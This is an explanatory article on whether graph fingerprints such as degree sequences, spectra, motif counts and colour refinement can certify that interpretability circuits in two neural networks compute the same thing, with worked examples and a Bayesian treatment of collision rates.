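# Can incomplete graph invariants certify that circuits in two neural networks compute the same thing?

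## Circuits as graphs, and what counts as the same circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, but nobody writes down the method those weights carry out, so researchers have to recover it by analysing the network's parts. The result is usually a circuit, a small part of the network that produces one behaviour, such as completing a date or picking the right name in a sentence. Researchers draw circuits as graphs, with nodes for the parts and arrows for the information that flows between them.

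After finding a circuit in one network, a researcher may want to know whether another network contains it too. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that if a small model and a large one solve a task in the same way, an analysis of the small one will apply to both. A shortcut from graph theory is to compute an invariant, or fingerprint, from each circuit's graph separately and then compare the results. Most invariants that are quick to compute are incomplete, meaning that two different graphs can have the same one. Whether an incomplete invariant can certify that two networks compute the same thing depends on what the graph of a circuit contains and on what "the same" means.

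### From network to graph

Most current language models are transformers, which are well suited to being drawn as graphs. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs all read from one running sum, the residual stream, and add their results to it. Because these results are added together, a head in an early layer can feed directly into an MLP many layers later, and the graph has an edge between them. Every edge points from input towards output, so the graph has no loops and is called a directed acyclic graph.

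A circuit is a subgraph of this computational graph that someone claims produces a given behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the original definition for image models, in which the nodes are features and the edges are the network's own weights between them. These circuits often have fewer than a dozen features. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something a human can name, such as a curve at a certain angle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, allows the nodes to be either features or whole components such as heads and MLPs. The researcher chooses the type of node before comparing circuits, and a graph of heads will never match a graph of features, even if both describe the same mechanism.

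### Extracting a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the workflow that earlier researchers had followed by hand and automates its most tedious step. One test case uses GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model completes the year with 18 or higher. The researcher collects many such prompts, picks a score for the behaviour, in this case the probability of later years minus the probability of earlier ones, and prepares corrupted prompts in which the starting year doesn't rule out any completion.

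The next step is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on the normal prompt but overwrites the value at one node, or along one edge, with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the output barely changes, that part was not carrying anything the behaviour needed. Some researchers overwrite with zeros or an average instead. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from a real corrupted prompt because, they argue, zeros and averages push the model into states it would never reach by itself.

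Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), does this edge by edge, working backwards from the output node. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn by letting that edge carry its corrupted value. It then measures how far the output probabilities move from those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If removing the edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it permanently. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. On the year task, Conmy and colleagues ended with 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, all of which earlier work had found by hand.

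Later methods in this family changed the search more than the graph. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) chooses edges by gradient-based optimisation and finds GPT-2 circuits with less than half as many edges as earlier methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scores nodes instead and keeps the top 1 to 30 per cent for each prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, has 234 nodes at this level of detail, so its circuits are small graphs, ranging from two or three nodes to about seventy.

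Attribution graphs are larger. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) objected that heads and MLPs each do many unrelated jobs, and that single neurons often do too. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a single prompt, they then draw a graph with four kinds of node: the active features, the prompt's tokens, the output logits (the scores the model gives to possible next tokens), and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge's weight is the activity of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to that feature's total input.

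About a hundred features are active per token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows which information moved from one token to another but not why it moved.

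An ACDC circuit therefore describes a behaviour over a whole set of prompts, while an attribution graph describes one prompt. Both need a check on whether the retained part produces the behaviour. Faithfulness is how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated (replaced with uninformative values). It is a matter of degree, and according to Barez and colleagues a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Two distinct circuits in the same model can also both be faithful on the same task, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness.

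### Why the nodes have no common names

If two laboratories each train a network on the same task and extract a circuit from it, neuron 1 in one network need not be the counterpart of neuron 1 in the other. A small network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output shows why. It computes f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x), where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden neurons, W₂ holds the weights out of them, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero.

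| Hidden neuron | Weights in (row of W₁) | Weight out (entry of W₂) | Value on input (3, 1) | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −3 | 2 | −6 |

The output is 5. Swapping neurons 1 and 3, along with their weights, changes the rows of W₁ to (1, −1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and changes W₂ from (2, 5, −3) to (−3, 5, 2). The output is now −6 + 5 + 6, which is still 5, even though the networks seem to have little in common when their matrices are compared entry by entry. The two networks' outputs also match for every other input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

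Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, give the general form. For any permutation matrix P, replacing (W₂, W₁) by (W₂Pᵀ, PW₁) leaves the function unchanged: σ acts on each neuron separately, so the reordering passes straight through it, and Pᵀ then undoes P. Three neurons have six orderings and ten have more than three million. Training from a random start has no reason to prefer one of them. (Reordering is not the only change of weights that leaves the function alone; *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also lists rescaling.)

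Attention heads have the same problem. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's place within its layer is arbitrary in the standard transformer, so a finding about "layer 3, head 1" of one model gives no reason to look at the same position in another. Only the input tokens and output logits are anchored, meaning that they have names shared by any two networks with the same vocabulary. The nodes in between can be relabelled, that is, renamed or reordered without changing any connection, weight or node type.

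### Isomorphism and invariants

Graph theory has an exact notion of sameness up to relabelling. Let G and H be two directed graphs in which every node has a label (its type, say "attention head", or its shared name if it is anchored) and every edge has a weight. An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping φ from the nodes of G onto the nodes of H that meets three conditions:

- G has an edge from u to v exactly when H has an edge from φ(u) to φ(v).
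- The nodes v and φ(v) have the same label.
- The edge from u to v has the same weight as the edge from φ(u) to φ(v).

If such a mapping exists, the graphs are isomorphic. The two versions of the three-neuron network are isomorphic because exchanging neurons 1 and 3 maps one onto the other. In practice, the condition on weights is hard to meet, because corresponding weights in two networks trained from different random starts will hardly ever be exactly equal. Anyone who compares real circuits therefore has to round the weights, sort them into bins or ignore them, and each of these makes a match weaker evidence that the circuits compute the same thing.

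An invariant, or fingerprint, is a quantity I, such as the number of nodes, for which I(G) = I(H) whenever the graphs G and H are isomorphic. An invariant is complete if I(G) = I(H) also implies that G and H are isomorphic.

An incomplete invariant can fail to distinguish two circuits with only four nodes each. In the first, the input feeds two heads, A and B, and both feed the output. In the second, the input feeds A and the output, A feeds B, and B feeds the output. In both circuits, the input has two outgoing edges, each head has one edge in and one out, and the output has two incoming edges. A fingerprint that lists these counts for every node, along with the node's label, is therefore identical for the two circuits. But they are not isomorphic, since only the second has an edge from input to output. An interpretability researcher would care about this difference, because the heads work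 in parallel in the first circuit and in sequence in the second.

### Five senses of "same circuit"

People who say that two networks contain the same circuit might mean that the circuits are isomorphic, but the phrase has at least four other possible meanings.

1. Same labelled graph. The two circuits have the same nodes, by name, and the same edges. This works inside a single model, where *All Circuits Lead to Rome* measures the share of edges that two circuits have in common. Between separately trained networks it has no meaning for anything except the anchored nodes.
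2. Isomorphic graph. Some relabelling turns one circuit into the other.
3. Same function on all inputs. The circuits give equal outputs whatever goes in, and nothing about their insides has to agree. This is functional equivalence.
4. Same behaviour on the task's inputs. The outputs agree on the prompts that define the task, such as sentences about wars and years, and may differ anywhere else.
5. Same algorithm at a chosen level of description. Both circuits sort a list and then check it, say, though they may use different components and different numbers of them.

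The first four run from strict to loose, provided that the graph records every weight, the operation at every node, and the names of the inputs and outputs. Under that condition, identical labelled graphs are isomorphic, isomorphic graphs compute the same function, and equal functions agree on the task. Lim and colleagues prove the second implication for reorderings within a network's full computational graph. None of the implications holds in reverse. Extracted circuits seldom meet the condition. ACDC, for example, outputs a list of surviving edges, so comparing two such lists can establish only that the wiring matches.

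Sameness of algorithm can't be placed at the end of this scale, because its strictness depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva consider both extremes. If the description is the full circuit, only a circuit with exactly the same weights counts as equivalent. If the description is a single box that turns inputs into outputs, every circuit that produces the same outputs from the same inputs qualifies, so "same algorithm" means only "same input-output function".

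Two networks can behave alike but use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva designed six procedures by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a reordering of 1 to 10, and made a hundred transformers for each. Four of the procedures sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. All six hundred transformers are at least 96 per cent accurate, so they behave almost identically on the task's inputs. Describing them only as sorting or counting puts them in two groups, while a finer description separates all six procedures.

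### What researchers mean by universality

The universality hypothesis holds that analogous features and circuits form across different neural networks. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as one of three deliberately speculative claims. They suggested testing it by finding analogous features over several layers of several models, then showing that the same weight structure forms between them in each, which is close to testing for isomorphism. In a later interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah made a stronger claim, describing image models as "literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together". Olah and colleagues described their 2020 evidence as anecdotal. It consisted mainly of a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, that appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and other image models.

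Most researchers now mean something weaker. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that common principles exist, but each model implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, for instance to find the single reordering of five objects that equals two reorderings done in sequence. The networks consistently used one algorithm, which turns each element into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. But several families of matrices work for a given group, and the number and choice of families a network used varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues took this as strong evidence for weak universality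 and against strong universality.

The broader literature also leans toward weak universality. Bereska and Gavves's review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) and Barez and colleagues (2026) both conclude that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support weak universality, while the case for strong universality rests mostly on similarity scores between internal representations, and that recent studies have found those scores fragile. So researchers today usually use "universality" to mean the same algorithm at some level of description, often without stating the level. Isomorphic graphs would be evidence for strong universality, but weak universality does not predict them.

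Trott's minimal standard for sameness is that each model has components that meet the same functional definition, wherever they sit. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Such heads appeared in all four sizes at around the thousandth training step, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. Trott notes that an attention pattern is only a first sign of what a head does. Still, as is typical, whether the circuits count as the same depends on which properties have to match. *What, Where, and How* (2026) objects for this reason to treating universality as a single yes-or-no question.

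*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacks an operational specification and supplies one, under which two training runs have learned the same features if some rotation of activation space aligns their feature directions. Such a rotation can do more than relabel a graph's nodes: if the nodes are single coordinates of the residual stream, it mixes them, and no reordering can undo that. But if the nodes are the features themselves, rotating the whole space leaves the connections between them unchanged.

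## What equal and unequal fingerprints prove

Isomorphic graphs have equal fingerprints by definition, so two circuits that differ in even one fingerprint cannot be isomorphic, however many others agree. But two graphs can share a fingerprint without being isomorphic, as Grochow and Urisman note in *Graph Isomorphism and Representation Theory* (2026). In *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism* (2024), Anastos, Kwan and Moore give the simplest example, which is to count the edges at every node of each graph, sort the two lists and compare them. The graphs are not isomorphic if the lists differ, but the test is inconclusive if they match.

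Equal fingerprints prove that two graphs are isomorphic only when the invariant is complete on a class containing both graphs. The number of nodes, for instance, is complete on the class of unlabelled chains, because two chains of the same length are always isomorphic, but it is incomplete on almost every other class. Treating equal fingerprints as proof therefore requires naming a class, showing that the invariant is complete on it, and showing that both circuits belong to it.

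### Two circuits that agree on every count

As an example, two small circuits, A and B, each have four inputs, four AND units and one output node. Each input is either 0 or 1. Each AND unit reads two inputs and becomes active when both are 1. The output node counts the active units.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 reads | x1, x2 | x1, x2 |
| Unit 2 reads | x2, x3 | x1, x2 |
| Unit 3 reads | x3, x4 | x3, x4 |
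| Unit 4 reads | x4, x1 | x3, x4 |
| Nodes | 9 | 9 |
| Edges | 12 | 12 |
| Edges out of each input | 2 | 2 |
| Edges into and out of each unit | 2 in, 1 out | 2 in, 1 out |
| Edges into the output | 4 | 4 |
| Possible outputs | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 |

All the node counts, edge counts and degrees agree, but the circuits compute different functions. The units in B come in identical pairs, so its output is twice the number of active pairs and is always even. In A, setting x1 and x2 to 1 and the other inputs to 0 activates only unit 1, so the output is 1. Renaming B's inputs changes which input string produces which output, but every output is still even, so no renaming can make the two circuits compute the same function.

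The graphs are therefore not isomorphic either, because isomorphic graphs with the same operations at their nodes compute the same function up to the naming of inputs. A better-chosen invariant shows this directly. The number of pairs of units that read exactly the same inputs is 0 for A and 2 for B. However, colour refinement, a sophisticated fingerprint that compares nodes by their neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours and so on, gives A and B equal results. It fails in the same way to separate a ring of six nodes from two triangles, the standard example in *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (2015).

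Someone casually comparing the circuits' behaviour could miss the difference too. With the inputs named as in the table, A and B give the same output on 12 of the 16 input strings, and the average output over all 16 is 1 for both. If the task always switched on three or four inputs at once, the circuits would behave identically.

### Why adding more fingerprints may not help

An obvious remedy is to compute several fingerprints and require all of them to agree. The combined list S(G) = (I₁(G), …, Iₖ(G)) is itself an invariant. Two non-isomorphic graphs have the same S exactly when they match on every fingerprint in the list. S is therefore complete on a class of graphs only if every non-isomorphic pair in the class differs on at least one fingerprint.

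Adding invariants to the fingerprint doesn't guarantee this, and some add no information. For example, node and edge counts are redundant if the fingerprint already includes the full list of in-degrees, because the list's length is the number of nodes and its sum is the number of edges.

Chemists have worked out exactly where some stacks fail. In *Exploring the Limits of Graph Invariant- and Spectrum-Based Discrimination of (Sub)structures*, Rücker, Rücker and Meringer combined the Balaban index, a number calculated from the distances between nodes, with the spectrum, the eigenvalues of the matrix that records which nodes are joined. This stack has no collisions among connected graphs of up to seven nodes. Among the 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes, six pairs collide. Adding the eigenvalues of the distance matrix and two more chemical indices, for a total of five fingerprints, doesn't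 separate any of these pairs. On trees, which are connected graphs without cycles, the original stack first collides at 20 nodes.

A set of incomplete invariants can be jointly complete. *A computational approach to construct a multivariate complete graph invariant* reports a list of 97 numbers that distinguishes all connected graphs with nine or ten nodes, more than ten million in total. But the evidence comes from enumerating all of those graphs, and nobody can do that for graphs the size of a pruned attribution graph.

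There is also a family of invariants that is jointly complete on all graphs. As Seppelt recounts in a 2024 doctoral thesis, László Lovász proved in 1967 that two graphs are isomorphic exactly when every graph F has equally many homomorphisms into each of them. (A homomorphism maps nodes so that edges go to edges, though it may send several nodes to the same one.) The guarantee requires the counts for all F, but researchers who want a fingerprint that is quick to compute use only small F.

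In *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, Von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026) tested a set of more than thirty invariants, including the counts for connected graphs of up to five nodes, on 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. The full set separated 292 pairs, and four of the invariants were enough to separate the same number.

### How much an equal fingerprint is worth

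A certificate is a proof of a claim that anyone can check quickly. If a fingerprint is quick to compute, unequal values certify that two graphs differ, because anyone can recompute them. Equal values of an incomplete fingerprint are only evidence that the graphs match, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

Let p be the probability, before anyone computes a fingerprint, that the two circuits match, in the sense of being isomorphic. Let q be the collision rate, the probability that a non-matching pair has equal fingerprints anyway. Matching pairs always have equal fingerprints, so the total probability of seeing equal ones is p + (1 − p)q. The matching pairs' share of that total is

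P(match | equal fingerprints) = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose one pair in ten matches, so p = 0.1. If q is 0.01, the probability of a match rises to 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92. If q is 0.3, it rises only to 0.1/0.37, or about 0.27, and the circuits probably still differ. The probability reaches 1 only when q is 0, and it stays at p when q is 1.

The prior also matters. When a researcher searches a large collection for a rare match, p might be 0.01. Then, even with a collision rate of 0.01, a pair with equal fingerprints has only about a 50% chance of being a true match.

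For a stack of fingerprints, q is the share of non-matching pairs that collide on all of them. If two fingerprints each collide on 30 per cent of non-matching pairs and their failures are independent, both collide on 9 per cent, and with p = 0.1 the probability of a match is about 0.55. If they fail on the same pairs, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.27. The eight-node graphs that five fingerprints all fail to distinguish are a reason not to assume independence.

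### Measuring the collision rate on the right pairs

A fingerprint's collision rate depends on the population of pairs it is tested on. The stack that von Moos and colleagues tested distinguished all 160 pairs in two of the benchmark's four classes, but failed to distinguish 20 of 140 pairs of regular graphs and 88 of 100 pairs in a class built to defeat refinement tests. If the prior probability of a match, p, is 0.1, equal fingerprints would mean a 44 per cent chance of a match at the collision rate for regular graphs, and 11 per cent at the rate for the purpose-built ones.

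A computer can generate any number of random graphs, but testing fingerprints on them makes the fingerprints look far better than they are. In the standard model, a fair coin decides whether each possible edge is present. *Logical complexity of graphs* (2010) gives a theorem of Babai, Erdős and Selkow that, for large enough n, two rounds of colour refinement give every node of a random n-node graph its own colour with probability above 1 − n^(−1/7). When every node has its own colour, the final colours determine the graph up to isomorphism. The collision rate therefore tends to zero as random graphs grow, so equal fingerprints seem almost certain to mean that two graphs are isomorphic. But Anastos and colleagues point out that the same procedure is useless on its own for regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours, and it also fails on A and B.

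Circuits for the same task are much more alike than graphs whose edges are chosen by coin flips. They have the same kinds of input and output, often come from the same architecture, and were extracted by the same procedure, so even a non-matching pair will share many properties.

Sometimes fingerprints match because of how the graphs were built. In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026), Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri build graphs from patching experiments on GPT-2 Small, using a fixed set of nodes and keeping the five strongest outgoing edges at each node. Any two of these graphs have the same number of nodes and nearly the same out-degrees, whether or not the mechanisms have anything in common. A node-count fingerprint therefore has a collision rate of 1, so a match is no evidence that two circuits compute the same thing.

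Tie-breaking can have a similar effect. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten top-scoring attention heads in different versions of a model. The sets overlapped heavily when a fixed rule chose among heads with equal scores, and much less when the choice was random, so some of the apparent similarity came from the rule.

The best measurements again come from chemistry, where chemists routinely compare molecules by fingerprint. Blake, Deane and Imrie (2026), in *On the limitations of molecular representations*, computed four standard types of fingerprint for 10.3 billion molecules, with and without information about mirror-image forms. Depending on the fingerprint, between 2.2 and 40.5 per cent of the molecules shared theirs with at least one different molecule. Because q concerns pairs, these percentages are not values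 of q. With the best fingerprint, at most 31 molecules shared any one value, so two molecules drawn at random from the 10.3 billion would share a fingerprint less than once in ten billion draws.

Pairs of molecules that collide often differ by a slightly longer carbon chain, a larger ring or a relocated side group, which are changes that medicinal chemists make all the time. In one published example, such a change altered a compound's potency 180-fold. Some pairs collide on three types of fingerprint at once. The collision rate among closely related molecules therefore matters more to a chemist than the overall rate. The same applies to comparing two circuits trained for the same task, because they are closely related too.

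Random models can also give poor estimates of the number of collisions in a whole database. *Accelerating Large-Scale Cheminformatics Using a Byte-Offset Indexing Architecture for Terabyte-Scale Data Integration* (2026) reports 326 collisions between identifiers for about 177 million compounds, whereas the usual formula for random hashing predicts about 16. A possible explanation, which the paper labels speculative, is that real molecules cluster around common skeletons.

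Some real graphs, however, are easy to separate. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) found that three rounds of colour refinement separate all or almost all the non-isomorphic graphs in several common machine-learning benchmarks. Circuits might be this easy too. Testing that would mean extracting many circuits for one task, using an exact test to find the non-isomorphic pairs, and counting the collisions, which are pairs with equal fingerprints. If N independent pairs produce no collisions, that rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only collision rates above roughly 3/N. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.01 therefore takes about 300 non-isomorphic pairs with no collisions.

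### A node mapping as a certificate

An explicit node mapping avoids all of this estimation. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with each answer, and a simple, separate checker accepts or rejects the witness. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) explains that an accepted witness proves that the particular answer is correct. The user therefore doesn't have to trust the algorithm. For the claim that two circuits are isomorphic, the witness is the mapping φ from the nodes of one to the nodes of the other.

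Suppose a third circuit, C, has units that read (x1, x3), (x3, x2), (x2, x4) and (x4, x1). Someone claims that C is circuit A with x2 and x3 exchanged and the units left in order. To check this, we swap x2 and x3 in A's list of units. The pair (x1, x2) becomes (x1, x3), (x2, x3) becomes (x3, x2), (x3, x4) becomes (x2, x4), and (x4, x1) stays the same. All eight edges from inputs to units map to edges of C, and so do the four edges from units to the output. Because the mapping is one-to-one and both circuits have 12 edges, it covers every edge of C. The circuits are therefore isomorphic, and the proof doesn't use p or q.

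The same check works on large graphs. For an attribution graph with tens of thousands of edges, a computer compares each node's label with its counterpart's and looks up each edge once, along with its weight if the graph has weights. Finding the mapping can be much harder than checking it. If the graphs record only wiring, the mapping certifies only that the wiring matches.

A mapping that fails the check rules out only itself. Circuits A and B have 576 mappings that send inputs to inputs, units to units and the output to the output, so if one breaks an edge, the other 575 still need to be checked. A difference in a fingerprint, such as the number of units with identical inputs, rules out all 576 at once.

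When every easily computed fingerprint agrees but no mapping exists, readers have to trust a program that reports only "not isomorphic". *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (Banković, Drecun and Marić, 2021) addresses this by extending a standard algorithm for canonical forms, which are relabelled copies that are identical exactly when the graphs are isomorphic. The extended algorithm also writes out a proof that each canonical form is correct, and an independent checker verifies the proof step by step. If the two verified forms differ, the graphs are certifiably not isomorphic.

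## The main graph fingerprints, their cost and the graphs they confuse

Most graph fingerprints in use belong to one of six families: degree sequences, spectra, counts of small subgraphs, colour refinement, the higher-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman tests, and homomorphism counts. Their power to distinguish graphs increases roughly in that order, but spectra and colour refinement each separate some graphs that the other does not. Circuits A and B from the previous section are a useful first test. In A, four AND units read neighbouring pairs of inputs around a ring, while in B the units come in two identical pairs.

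### Degree sequences

The degree sequence lists every node's type and its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, in sorted order. Computing it takes one pass over the edges and a sort, which is a matter of seconds even for a million nodes. A and B have the same degree sequence. (Their Betti numbers, which count a graph's separate pieces and independent loops, agree too.)

So do the two four-node circuits in the first section, in which two attention heads work either in parallel or in sequence. A degree sequence records how many edges each node has but not which nodes those edges connect it to.

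### Spectra

The spectrum of a graph with n nodes is the list of all n eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix M, including repeats. M is an n × n table with a 1 in row u and column v if an edge runs from u to v, and a 0 otherwise. An eigenvalue of M is a number λ for which some non-zero vector z satisfies Mz = λz. The spectrum depends on the whole pattern of connections. It is an invariant because relabelling the nodes reorders the rows and columns of M in the same way, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

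The spectrum of M can't distinguish circuits with the same number of nodes. A circuit has no loops, so we can number its nodes so that every edge runs from a lower number to a higher one. All the non-zero entries of M then lie above the diagonal. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which here are all zero, so the spectrum of any circuit with n nodes is n zeros, with or without edge weights. The Laplacian, a common alternative that subtracts M from a diagonal matrix of out-degrees, is only slightly more useful. It is also triangular, so its eigenvalues are just the out-degrees.

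The usual remedy is to ignore the direction of the edges, which makes M symmetric. This separates A from B. Every edge in these circuits has a unit at one end and an input or the output at the other, so the non-zero eigenvalues are plus and minus the square roots of the non-zero eigenvalues of a smaller table, N, that records how many neighbours each pair of units shares. (The diagonal of N holds each unit's own number of neighbours, which is 3.)

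- In A, two units next to each other on the ring share an input and the output, and two opposite units share only the output. The first row of N is (3, 2, 1, 2), and the later rows shift it along. The eigenvalues of N are 8, 2, 2 and 0, so the spectrum of A is ±√8, ±√2 twice, and 0 three times.
- In B, identical units share all three neighbours and other pairs share only the output. The first row of N is (3, 3, 1, 1), its eigenvalues are 8, 4, 0 and 0, and the spectrum of B is ±√8, ±2, and 0 five times.

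However, no undirected, unlabelled fingerprint can separate the parallel and sequential two-head circuits, because both become a ring of four nodes without their arrows and node types. The singular values of M, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MMᵀ, take direction into account and require about the same amount of computation. They are √2, √2, 0 and 0 for the parallel circuit, and about 1.62, 1, 0.62 and 0 for the sequential one. They also separate A from B.

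Even on ordinary undirected graphs, the spectrum is incomplete. The classic example is the star K₁,₄, a central node with four neighbours, and a ring of four nodes plus one isolated node. Both graphs have the eigenvalues 2, −2 and three zeros, although only the star is connected. The degree sequence distinguishes them, even though it seems a weaker fingerprint. The spectrum does distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, which have equal degrees.

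Computing the full spectrum of a graph with n nodes takes about n³ steps. At a billion steps per second, that is nearly instant for 100 nodes but takes minutes for 10,000 and decades for a million. The matrix for a million nodes would also fill about eight terabytes. Programs can still find a few of the largest eigenvalues of a graph that size if it has few edges, but those make a weaker fingerprint than the full spectrum.

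### Small-subgraph counts

A motif is a small connected pattern of nodes and edges, and a motif fingerprint records how often each pattern of a given size occurs. A and B have the same count for every directed three-node motif. Each circuit has eight chains from an input through a unit to the output, four pairs of units that share a source, and ten pairs of nodes that share a target. Because neither circuit contains a triangle, these counts follow from the degree sequence and add no information to it.

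Four-node motifs distinguish the two circuits. The motif in which two inputs each feed the same two units occurs twice in B and never in A.

Counts of four-node motifs also fail to distinguish larger versions of the same circuits. Suppose one circuit has six inputs in a single ring and another has six inputs in two rings of three. In both circuits, each of six units reads a neighbouring pair of inputs, and all six units feed one output. In the second circuit, the shortest loop that avoids the output has six nodes. A motif with up to five nodes is too small to contain such a loop, so it occurs equally often in both circuits. For any fixed motif size, sufficiently long rings give the two circuits equal counts.

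The time needed to count motifs depends on their size and on how unevenly edges are spread across the graph's nodes. Checking every set of k nodes takes on the order of nᵏ steps. A pruned attribution graph with 500 nodes contains about 2.6 billion sets of four nodes, which a computer can check, and about 255 billion sets of five. In sparse graphs, a program can grow each motif outwards from a node and skip the disconnected sets. This makes four-node counts possible on very large graphs if no node has a huge number of neighbours. An output node with a million incoming edges has about 500 billion pairs of neighbours.

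Counting triangles reduces to matrix multiplication, which has become faster in theory. The Computational Complexity blog post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the number of steps for multiplying two n × n matrices to about n^2.25 in October 2026. According to the post, OpenAI proved in November that no method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can improve on that exponent. Methods with such low exponents tend to have overheads that outweigh the gain at any practical size, so real programs still take roughly n³ steps.

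For larger motifs, the theory has become less certain. The exponential-time hypothesis, a conjectured minimum on the time needed to solve certain logic problems, implied that finding k mutually connected nodes takes time that grows as n to a power proportional to k. OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026. But Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that its consequences may still be true, so counting large motifs may still take that long.

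### Colour refinement

Colour refinement, or 1-WL, starts by giving each node a colour that stands for its type. In every round, each node gets a new colour determined by its old colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. In a directed graph, incoming and outgoing neighbours are counted separately. The process stops when a round no longer splits any group of same-coloured nodes, and the fingerprint is the number of nodes of each final colour. A program can refine two graphs together, as one graph with two disconnected parts, so that a colour means the same thing in both.

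One round of colour refinement separates the parallel and sequential two-head circuits. In the parallel circuit, each head takes the input and feeds the output. In the sequential circuit, the first head feeds another head, so it gets a colour that no node in the parallel circuit has.

Refinement leaves the three starting colours of A and B unchanged, because in both circuits each input feeds two units, each unit receives two inputs and feeds the output, and the output receives signals from four units. If the inputs had names shared by both circuits, those names would serve as starting colours and one round would separate A from B. Without shared names, refinement cannot distinguish A from B, just as it cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two triangles.

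Even so, colour refinement is the strongest of these fingerprints that is fast to compute on graphs of every size. *Scaling Weisfeiler-Leman Expressiveness Analysis to Massive Graphs with GPUs* (Biondi, Tribastone and Tschaikowski, 2026) describes the classical algorithm, which takes on the order of m log n steps for a graph with n nodes and m edges. For a million nodes with ten edges each, that is about 200 million steps. The paper's own randomised method runs on graphics processors and was up to 138 times faster than the classical algorithm. It repeatedly gives every colour class a random number, adds up the numbers of each node's neighbours, and splits any class whose members have different totals. The chance of an error is at most one in a billion.

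This method has two limitations as a fingerprint. Biondi and colleagues add up the weights of a node's edges to each colour class, so edges weighing 1 and 3 count the same as two edges weighing 2. An isomorphism must preserve the individual weights, so the sum loses information that could distinguish two circuits. They also split graphs that don't fit in memory into batches, and have coloured graphs with more than 30 billion edges this way. The batched colouring can be finer than the true one, by an amount that depends on how the program divides the edges. Two isomorphic graphs could therefore get different results, so a batched colouring isn't always an invariant. A graph with a million nodes fits in memory and doesn't need batches.

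### The k-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman tests

The original Weisfeiler–Leman test, now known as 2-WL, colours ordered pairs of nodes. A pair (v, w) starts with one of three colours, depending on whether v and w are the same node, joined by an edge, or neither. Node types and edge directions add more starting colours. In each round, the algorithm records the colour of (v, x) together with the colour of (x, w) for every node x, and uses the multiset of these records as the new colour of (v, w).

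This separates A from B in one round because the new colour of a pair of units includes how many neighbours they share. In A, four pairs of units share two neighbours and two pairs share one. In B, two pairs share three neighbours and four pairs share one.

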